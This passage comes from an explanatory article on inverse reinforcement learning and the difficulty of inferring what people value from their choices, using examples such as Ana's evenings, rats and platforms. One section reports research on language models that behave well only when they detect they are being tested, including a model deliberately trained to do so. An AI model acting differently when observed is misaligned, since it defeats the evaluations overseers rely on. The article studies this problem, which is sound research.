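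Researchers with only one environment often add an assumption instead. Economists commonly fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In a bus maintenance study that Kang uses as an example, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a known cost. Some machine learning methods assume that reward depends only on the state, not the action. If the machine fixes the reward for television at zero in both of Ana's states, the only reward function left is the one that rewards calling. If it assumes that only the state matters, the only one left, up to a constant, is the one that rewards being in touch. These two standard assumptions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what Ana values, based on the same evenings.

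Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction on her preferences. That is fair as long as nothing changes, but the choice of anchor affects what the machine predicts when her friends start dropping in. Kang also shows that the state-only assumption is not enough for adversarial IRL, a popular method that tries to separate reward from potential. The method also needs actions whose outcomes are certain, a suitably connected set of states, and training that reaches its exact theoretical end point.

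Asking people to compare options can reveal more than watching them act. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the reward of every possible step exactly, partly because a judge could compare a single step with doing nothing. The proof assumes that the judges' errors follow a given formula exactly. It also doesn't cover steps that are impossible in the environment, such as taking the drip on one of Ana's ordinary evenings.

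### Choosing the experiments

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to know which environments would be most informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments that share one reward function but differ in what actions lead to. The learner first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

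They tested this on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simulated expert. After 100 demonstrations in a set of ten environments, they tested each method on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the reward lost in the worst of these, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied sets, a reward learned in one environment transferred about equally badly to every other, while in the unevenly varied sets some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

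| How the learner chose environments | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Used one environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Took each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Took each in turn, then chose | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Chose from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Variety accounts for most of the improvement in the evenly varied sets, and careful choice matters more in the uneven ones. In a second test, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with three goals. A learner that chose from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that all the ordinary squares were worth the same.

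Villin and colleagues also prove that the error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. For an environment outside the set, a second error can remain, caused by parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Further demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it. The reward for Ana's drip could easily be one of these parts. We can learn about the drip from a bath only if the same weight on pleasure applies to both. In the experiments, every combination of state and action had its own weight, so with that setup we could learn what Ana thinks of the drip only by offering it to her. An experimenter can block the exits of a maze, but nobody should offer a person the drip as a test, because it is irreversible.

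The tests were also small and favourable to the method. The largest had 49 states, and the simulated experts made errors in exactly the way the learner assumed. The theory does extend to experts who depart from the assumed formula, but this adds an error that grows with the departure.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

Another response is to look for every reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour, instead of just one. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes how recent work redefines IRL as finding this "feasible set", and *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) gives algorithms for estimating it from a fixed record of behaviour. For Ana's original two options, the set would include the whole line of weights, which reflects the evidence better than one arbitrary point on it.

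The machine still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that reward functions in the feasible set may lead to different policies in a new environment. They plan with a centroid, a kind of average over the set. Averaging can go badly wrong for Ana. If the machine gives equal weight to the three reward functions in the table, the call has an average reward of 1.58 and the drip 19.8. It would connect the drip, even though the call has the highest reward under two of the three functions, because the drip's reward under the third is so large. The machine would make the same choice if it followed Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the mean reward.

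A more cautious machine could pick the option whose lowest possible reward is highest. It would choose the call, whose lowest reward is 1.29, over the drip, whose lowest is −10. But for almost any unfamiliar option, a large feasible set will contain some reward function that rates it terribly, so this machine would rarely try anything new. A machine that represents its uncertainty about the reward function could also ask Ana or wait, which is the idea behind assistance games.

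### When the machine is the one under observation

Developers face a similar problem when they try to infer an AI system's objectives from its behaviour in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that this case is harder than ordinary IRL. Results about identifying rewards usually assume that people behave the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data. But a language model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as the format of the questions, and behave differently when those signs are absent.

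Santos-Grueiro proves that if two possible sets of objectives produce the same behaviour throughout a finite series of tests and different behaviour elsewhere, those tests cannot distinguish them. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the important one is that a model with the wrong objectives could behave well in every test. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models.

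Suppose an agent has to cross a grid where a bridge spans deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. An agent that always avoids lava would pass the tests, but so would one that needs the guardrails to find its way, or one that takes a risky shortcut whenever they are missing. Developers couldn't tell from the test results alone whether an agent was safe, clumsy or pursuing a different goal.

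More realistic tests do help. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use:

difference ≤ √(2 × information)

The difference is the largest gap in the probability of any type of response. The information is how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If they reveal 0.02 nats, the gap is at most 20 percentage points, and if they reveal nothing, the gap is zero.

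Developers can also vary the environment, as they would for a person. Højmark and colleagues did something like this when they changed what o3 believed about its grader, though their results cover only the conflicts they constructed. Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model, but notes that showing that particular internal features correspond to robust alignment remains an open problem.

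Some situations are very hard to reproduce in a test. Developers can pretend to offer a model control over people who cannot stop it, but they can't safely make the offer real. If the model recognises the pretence, they learn as little about what it would do with that power as an observer of Ana's evenings learns about the drip.

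## Learning from people who make mistakes

The machine inferred that Ana values a call 1.39 more than television by assuming that she is noisily rational with β equal to 1. Even if that assumption is correct, her choices in the evenings don't determine the weights she gives to pleasure and company, and they don't show that the assumption is correct. The table gives the difference in reward that the same eight calls imply under other assumptions.

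| How Ana chooses | Reward for call minus reward for television | Predicted share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, β = 2 | 0.69 | 80% |
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Tends to pick the worse option, β = −1 | −1.39 | 80% |
| Calls on 80% of evenings out of habit, whatever the rewards | Any number, including zero | 80% |

A β of 2 is fairly harmless because it halves all of Ana's rewards and keeps them in the same order. A β of −1 reverses that order, which would mean that Ana prefers television and keeps phoning her friends by mistake. A machine that used this value would try to help her by keeping her off the phone.

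Researchers use the term "planner" for the assumed link between a person's reward function and their behaviour. The planner includes the person's errors and biases. If nobody knows the planner, the machine has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They suppose that the machine already knows the person's whole policy π, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. A planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy *p*(*R*), and the pair explains the person if *p*(*R*) = π. At least three simple pairs always do:

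- a rational planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does in each state and 0 for anything else
- an anti-rational planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a fixed habit that produces π whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything

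The reversal works for any pair, however realistic. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function. Given −*R*, −*p* produces *p*(*R*), which is π again, because the two minus signs cancel. So for every account of Ana as someone who pursues *R* imperfectly, there is an equally accurate account of her as someone who avoids *R* imperfectly. The habit works with any reward function, so no behaviour could rule out any reward function.

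Observing people in more environments often helps when the planner is known, but not here, because an unknown planner could do anything in each new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

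They call their proof trivial, and similar results hold throughout machine learning, since no method can learn from data without making assumptions. The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, but their main result is that this fails here.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has four steps.

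1. Anyone who has a planner and reward function that explain Ana can get her policy by running the planner on the reward function. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program that produces her policy needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the three pairs in the list.
3. All three are therefore within a few lines of the simplest explanation possible.
4. A sensible account of Ana needs only two minus signs to become its opposite, so the two are about equally simple.

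Choosing the simplest explanation therefore gives a machine no basis for rejecting the habit or the anti-rational planner, and no good way to tell a sensible reward function from its negative.

The sensible account is probably much longer than the three in the list, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Unlike the fixed habit, a sensible planner has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner also has to settle questions on which people disagree. In another study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and individuals sometimes change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational.

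The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ana is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, a term that has no agreed definition. The lack of a definition does little to weaken their argument, because designing such a language would already require knowing what Ana wants.

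People do judge each other's preferences, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour, which the paper calls normative assumptions. A machine would need some as well. The weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to reject the anti-rational planner, but not the fully rational one. The fully rational planner is more dangerous in practice because it sounds reasonable. It treats every mistake as a preference, so a machine that accepted it would conclude that on two of her ten evenings Ana wanted exactly what she got.

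### Prediction and improvement

Paul Christiano had raised the same difficulty in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a plan in which a machine observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions as it goes. He likes that researchers can start building such systems now. To find out what would remain difficult, he supposes that the machine has unlimited computing power and data about human behaviour. He thinks nobody knows how to solve even this "easy" version of the problem.

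The machine is supposed to do better than the person it learns from. With unlimited data, it could predict that Ana will watch television next Tuesday, but it couldn't learn from more accurate predictions whether watching television would be a mistake. It would need to know this to decide whether to help her by switching the television on or by reminding her to phone someone.

In a 2017 post, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned about misspecification in IRL, meaning errors caused by wrong assumptions about how people choose. Researchers could easily miss these errors because they normally judge a model by its predictions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites the warning and gives an example. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work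 and finishes late. A machine that explains this behaviour by a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

### Modelling particular mistakes

One response is to build known biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount short delays very steeply. A simple version divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *d*. Today, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

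In the simulations, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice prefers the vegetarian café, but she takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model infers preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. From Alice's route, it infers that either she chooses very randomly or she likes the café better overall, but not enough to resist a nearby doughnut. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

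In a test with three lunches, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Using a model without hyperbolic discounting, Evans and colleagues inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Their full model gave a probability of 59% that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought the person preferred it. The judges' answers support the model only weakly, because the stated margin of error was 7 percentage points, which is consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 120 judges rated temptation the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's, although they had already seen evidence that the person liked the café. Evans and colleagues could compare their model only with other people's opinions, and if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, those opinions rest on shared assumptions too.

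People can also fail to notice an option. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe someone who wants coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. The only way in is through an unlocked building, but she assumes it is locked and settles for a fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows the building is unlocked, and assumes she knows it too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

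Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes in which some blocks had passable gaps. In the hardest case, a simulated walker who didn't notice the gaps reached the preferred goal in only one maze of three. Standard IRL confidently inferred the wrong preference. A version that also inferred whether the walker had noticed the gaps identified the correct preference, as did 70% of 100 human participants. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of the participants were right. But the researchers had specified in their model exactly what a walker might overlook, and they acknowledge that a real city has far too many such things to list in advance.

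Ana's record could have the same problem. If no friend was free on the two evenings she watched television, she called a friend every evening she could, and the estimate of 1.39 is too low. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error, in which the machine is wrong about which options a person had.

### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Their demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were impulsive, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type had a second version with random noise.

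The researchers tried two ways around the impossibility theorem. In one, they gave the network 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, so that it could learn the planner before inferring any rewards. In the other, they gave it no known rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, assuming that people are close to optimal. The network then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table compares these methods with fixed assumptions about the planner. The first column of figures shows how much of the available reward an optimal agent would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, averaged over all twelve demonstrators. The second shows how often each method predicted the perfect demonstrator's moves on new maps.

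| Method | Share of available reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards first | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is very close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method that assumed nothing about rationality predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. Starting from a perfect planner accounted for nearly all the improvement in inferring their goals, even though most of the demonstrators were not perfect.

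Shah and colleagues were cautious about their learned planners because a neural network plans only approximately. With an exact planning algorithm, the inferred rewards scored 98.1% for the perfect demonstrator, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results support this for the six demonstrators without noise, but the exact algorithm did worse for five of the six noisy ones and scored only 8.7% for the noisily rational one. Its average was 71.9%, well below either learned planner. The experiments used small simulated worlds where each demonstrator had the same bias in every task, which is a strong assumption to make about a person.

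### When mistakes help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Asking people for it wouldn't solve this, since the researchers would then need to know how biased the answers were.

They altered the equation that defines optimal planning, one part at a time, to produce eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. They created 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 64 possible reward functions, and gave the machine the correct model of the person's bias. For seven of the eight kinds, the machine inferred the reward function more accurately from a person with at least one degree of the bias than from a fully rational person. The exception was a bias in how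 people perceive gains and losses.

In one of their simulations, a rational driver stuck behind another car merges in the same way whether or not the driver cares much about speed, so the machine learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who doesn't stays in lane, so the machine can tell them apart. Ana's two evenings of television are informative for a similar reason.

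The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the machine wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses. When it knew the kind of bias but only roughly its strength, it still did better than when it assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for psychologists, whose experiments could supply that rough knowledge. The theorem still applies, though, because the knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour itself.

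### Newer models of imperfect people

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers another imperfection: people may still be finding out what they like. A film viewer, for example, might try several genres before settling on thrillers. The machine sees the viewer's choices but not how much the viewer enjoys them. If the machine assumes only that the viewer improves with time, so that the average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can do almost as well as the viewer by always recommending whatever the viewer chose last. But the paper proves that no method can then guarantee to recover how much better thrillers are than the alternatives. The machine can learn this difference from the long-run frequencies of the viewer's choices under much stronger assumptions, namely that the viewer is noisily rational, with a known β and estimates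 that approach the truth.

Other people plan only a short way ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted several planners that share one reward function but plan different distances ahead, then learned which mixture of them applies in each situation. They used records of 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing an overtaking game. On new episodes, their method predicted 64.7% of actions in the first game, up from 54.9% with a standard method, and 71.8% in the second, up from 62.9%. But the reward function it inferred was consistent with the standard method's, and nobody knows the players' real one, so the results don't show that the new method inferred the players' goals more accurately.

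An apparent mistake may also be a sensible response to information missing from the data. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the hospital's data omit blood pressure, a researcher using standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are close to optimal, and calculate the smallest hidden adjustment to each patient's rewards that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal.

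They applied this to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. Standard IRL matched 63.2% of the clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4%. When the researchers hid everything but the time, the method needed adjustments more than twice as large, which suggests that the size of the adjustments tracks missing information. The method fits each patient's adjustment after seeing how the clinicians treated that patient, so the 89.4% does not measure how well it predicts treatment. It also assumes that clinicians make few errors, so it would count real errors as missing information.

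A learner may be able to infer from several imperfect people what it could not infer from any one of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, set a limit on how far each demonstrator could be from optimal, then kept only the reward functions consistent with every limit. They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the inferred reward function, the truly best route fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to what demonstrators do often, and most of them missed most of the shortcuts.

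The researchers had to supply the limits on each person's errors, which serve as a normative assumption here. The demonstrators' knowledge also has to differ. If all 20 had known the same shortcut, the extra people would have added very little.

### How much a small error costs

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct planner leads to a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The noisily rational model tolerates a wrong but positive value of β, because this only rescales the rewards. It does not tolerate a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. They showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even mild errors of these kinds can cause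 large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose Ana phones her friends only to stay in touch, and each evening in touch is worth 1.54 to her, given her true discount factor of 0.9. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will infer from the same calls that each such evening is worth 2.77. If it could put her in touch immediately by taking away 2 units of something else she values, it would, and she would be worse off.

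*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) considers continuous actions, such as choosing the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who differs from the machine's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but whose reward function is very far from the one the machine infers. They give this person slightly odd habits at exactly the steering angles the machine recorded. They point out that real people are unlikely to have biases that fit a dataset so precisely.

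The good news requires behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / *c*) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model measures how far its probabilities for each action are from the person's real ones, in the states the person visits. The constant *c* measures how quickly the observed behaviour becomes unlikely as the weights move away from the best fit. If the bound holds, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the weights, so a more accurate model of the person would reliably lead to better estimates of what they want. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, using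 simulated biases and demonstrations from real people.

This is probably the best theoretical reason for optimism about learning from imperfect people, but it doesn't apply to Ana's two weights. A line of weights fits her evenings equally well, so moving along that line never makes her behaviour less likely, and *c* is zero. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming only one reward function fits best.

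They also limit the error in the weights, not the harm a machine might do with them, because some new environments greatly amplify small errors. Rane and colleagues give a formula for a related case, in which a person misunderstands what their actions lead to and the machine doesn't realise it. The machine's performance can fall by at most an amount proportional to the size of the misunderstanding times γ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That multiplier is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

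The drip also multiplies any error in the weight for pleasure by 100, because it supplies 100 units of pleasure. Suppose Ana's true weights are 0.01 for pleasure and 1.37 for company, which gives the call a reward of about 1.40 and the drip 1.00. A machine that estimates the weights as 0.02 and 1.35 is only slightly off, and it will predict her ordinary evenings as well as it would with the true weights. But it calculates a reward of about 1.41 for the call and 2.00 for the drip, so it connects the drip.

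## When people's choices and their good come apart

Marcus's intravenous dopamine drip would not make anyone happy, because dopamine in the blood barely enters the brain. Doctors use such drips to raise dangerously low blood pressure. The nanny could instead use L-DOPA, a Parkinson's drug that does reach the brain, which turns it into dopamine. But these surges of dopamine don't lead people to report more pleasure either.

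This is a small slip for a magazine article, but the reason the drip would fail matters for IRL. Dopamine seems to make people pursue things without making them enjoy them more, and IRL learns from what people pursue.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that contradicted this view. Rats can't report how much they enjoy something, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and colleagues expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but the drugs made no difference.

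The researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, and they could still learn to gape at the taste in dislike. Rats with raised dopamine pursued and ate more food, but showed no sign of enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge call the motivation to pursue a reward "wanting" and the enjoyment of it "liking", in quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling.

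The evidence from people is similar. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them. In a study by Fischman, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day the choice was between salt water and a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. An IRL system with only the record of presses would have assigned a positive reward to something the users didn't enjoy and didn't know they were getting.

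Ordinary doses of cocaine do feel good, probably in part because they release the brain's own opioids. In rats, opioids can at least double the signs of liking, but only at a few "hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre each. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuit for liking as smaller and more fragile than the one for wanting, and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. A competent nanny would therefore target the hotspots instead of dopamine. The thought experiment still works with a different drug, and the 100 units of pleasure in Ana's table are based on the assumption that the machine has found one.

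Wanting and liking may rarely separate this sharply in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes the separation as a departure from the norm that often involves artificial interference with dopamine. This is reassuring about Ana's phone calls but less so about a dopamine drip, because the drip would interfere with dopamine artificially.

### Rats at the pedal

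Bostrom's electrodes have a similar history. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work to give themselves electric shocks in certain parts of the brain. In the experiments, which Olds (1958) describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a rat with a permanently implanted electrode sat in a small box with a pedal. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. The pedal produced no other reward.

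Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With current in a rewarding area, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. Rates were highest with electrodes deep in the brain, reaching 7,000 presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

The rats might just have been stuck in a repetitive movement, so Olds tried other tests. In a maze with a pedal at the end, the rats' first run took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet received any current on the fourth day, so they were running towards something they remembered. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one pedal, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. Well-fed rats accepted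 more painful foot shocks for this than rats that had gone 24 hours without food accepted to reach a meal. Olds had also written in 1956 that a hungry rat often ignored available food to stimulate itself.

Olds called these sites "pleasure centers", though in a final 1977 publication he left open whether they produced pleasure. Berridge and Valenstein tested this in 1991 with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a typical self-stimulation site. The current made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but it did not increase their signs of liking sweet tastes. If anything, they showed more disgust.

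Human cases are few and hard to interpret. Robert Heath implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients in the 1950s and 1960s, and later described a young man, known as B-19, who avidly pressed the button that delivered the current. One aim of the treatment was to change the man's sexual orientation, which doctors now recognise as unethical. Heath wrote that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, but did not quote him saying so. It made him want sex more, and never served as a substitute for it.

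In 2008 Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives a lot of dopamine, in people with depression. They saw no signs that it gave the patients pleasure, and the patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. During stimulation, one man remarked that he had never visited Cologne's famous cathedral, and he went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, 12 years after she had last enjoyed it.

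This doesn't rule out an electrode that produces bliss, and some electrodes do relieve pain or depression. But the fact that someone keeps pressing a button is not good evidence that it feels good.

### What a learner would conclude from the rat

Suppose that a hungry rat can choose between the pedal and food, and picks the pedal 95 times out of 100. A machine that assumes noisily rational choice with β equal to 1 infers that

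R(pedal) − R(food) = ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94

If the rat chose the pedal over food every time, a larger estimated difference in reward between the two would always fit its choices better, and only the machine's prior would keep the estimate finite. A machine that used this estimate to serve the rat would keep the current on and stop providing food. The rat would starve, even though the machine had predicted its choices very well.

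The problem is easier to see if we split what drives the choice into two parts. Suppose the rat picks options according to how much it likes them, plus a bonus *b* that the current adds to wanting the pedal. Then the machine has learned only that

liking for pedal + *b* − liking for food = 2.94

If food is worth 1, *b* is 3.94 when the current gives no pleasure and zero when the current is worth 3.94. The electrified grid wouldn't help the machine choose between these accounts, because a rat will cross the grid to get something it wants, whether or not it likes what it gets.

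Lip-licking might help, because it isn't a choice. But a machine that used it would have to assume that liking matters and the bonus doesn't. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann described. Most people would probably accept it for the rat, but they might hesitate to accept it for a mountaineer who wants to reach the summit and doesn't enjoy much of the climb.

### Potato chips and long sessions

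Online platforms already infer what people want from what they do, on a huge scale. For example, a platform may learn that people who see a certain kind of video stay longer, and then show more of them. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, says that recommender systems and IRL both assume that people's choices always reveal what they truly want. Under that assumption, addiction is impossible by definition. Lehman's description fits simpler IRL methods, but some others model temptation explicitly.

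Lehman illustrates the concern with a simulated person who moves around a grid looking for ways to meet needs such as shelter and belonging. Each square has a salience, which determines how attractive it is, and a separate rate at which it meets a need. Some squares are very attractive to a person seeking belonging but barely meet that need, like a social media feed for someone lonely. Lehman builds this gap between attraction and benefit into the grid, so the example shows what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it happens.

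Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can still serve them badly. The paper compares it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

The model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". Each post or video has a probability *p* of appealing to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and after each item there is a probability *q* that its interest continues. Time spent on the platform also costs the user *W* per item, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.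 The averages are

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when system 2 is no longer interested but system 1 continues. System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and doesn't if the value would be negative.

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more "moreish", the paper's term for a higher *p*.

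| *p* | Average items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

If a platform measured welfare by session length, welfare would appear to rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user a value of zero.

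Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If *p* stays at 0 and better content raises *q* to about 0.93, sessions also last 14 items, but they are worth 7 to the user instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length alone. Moreish content isn't always bad, either. If each item's value rises from 1.5 to 1.7 as *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, the user's total value rises from 5 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

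In this model, the decision to open the app is more informative than the decision to keep scrolling, because system 2 makes it. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much. The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. That seems reasonable for eating potato chips, but a person who let system 2 make every decision might be dull company.

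Some evidence supports this concern. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to give up social media. These people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. The experiments don't show which content was responsible, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra hour of use reveals a benefit.

### If the drip really worked

So far we have considered people who may pursue things that give them little pleasure. The nanny's drip is supposed to give Ana enormous pleasure, so we also need to ask whether the drip would be bad for her.

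The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar question in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you float in a tank. You couldn't tell these experiences from real ones. Nozick argued that people still have reasons to refuse the machine, so pleasure isn't all that matters to them. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

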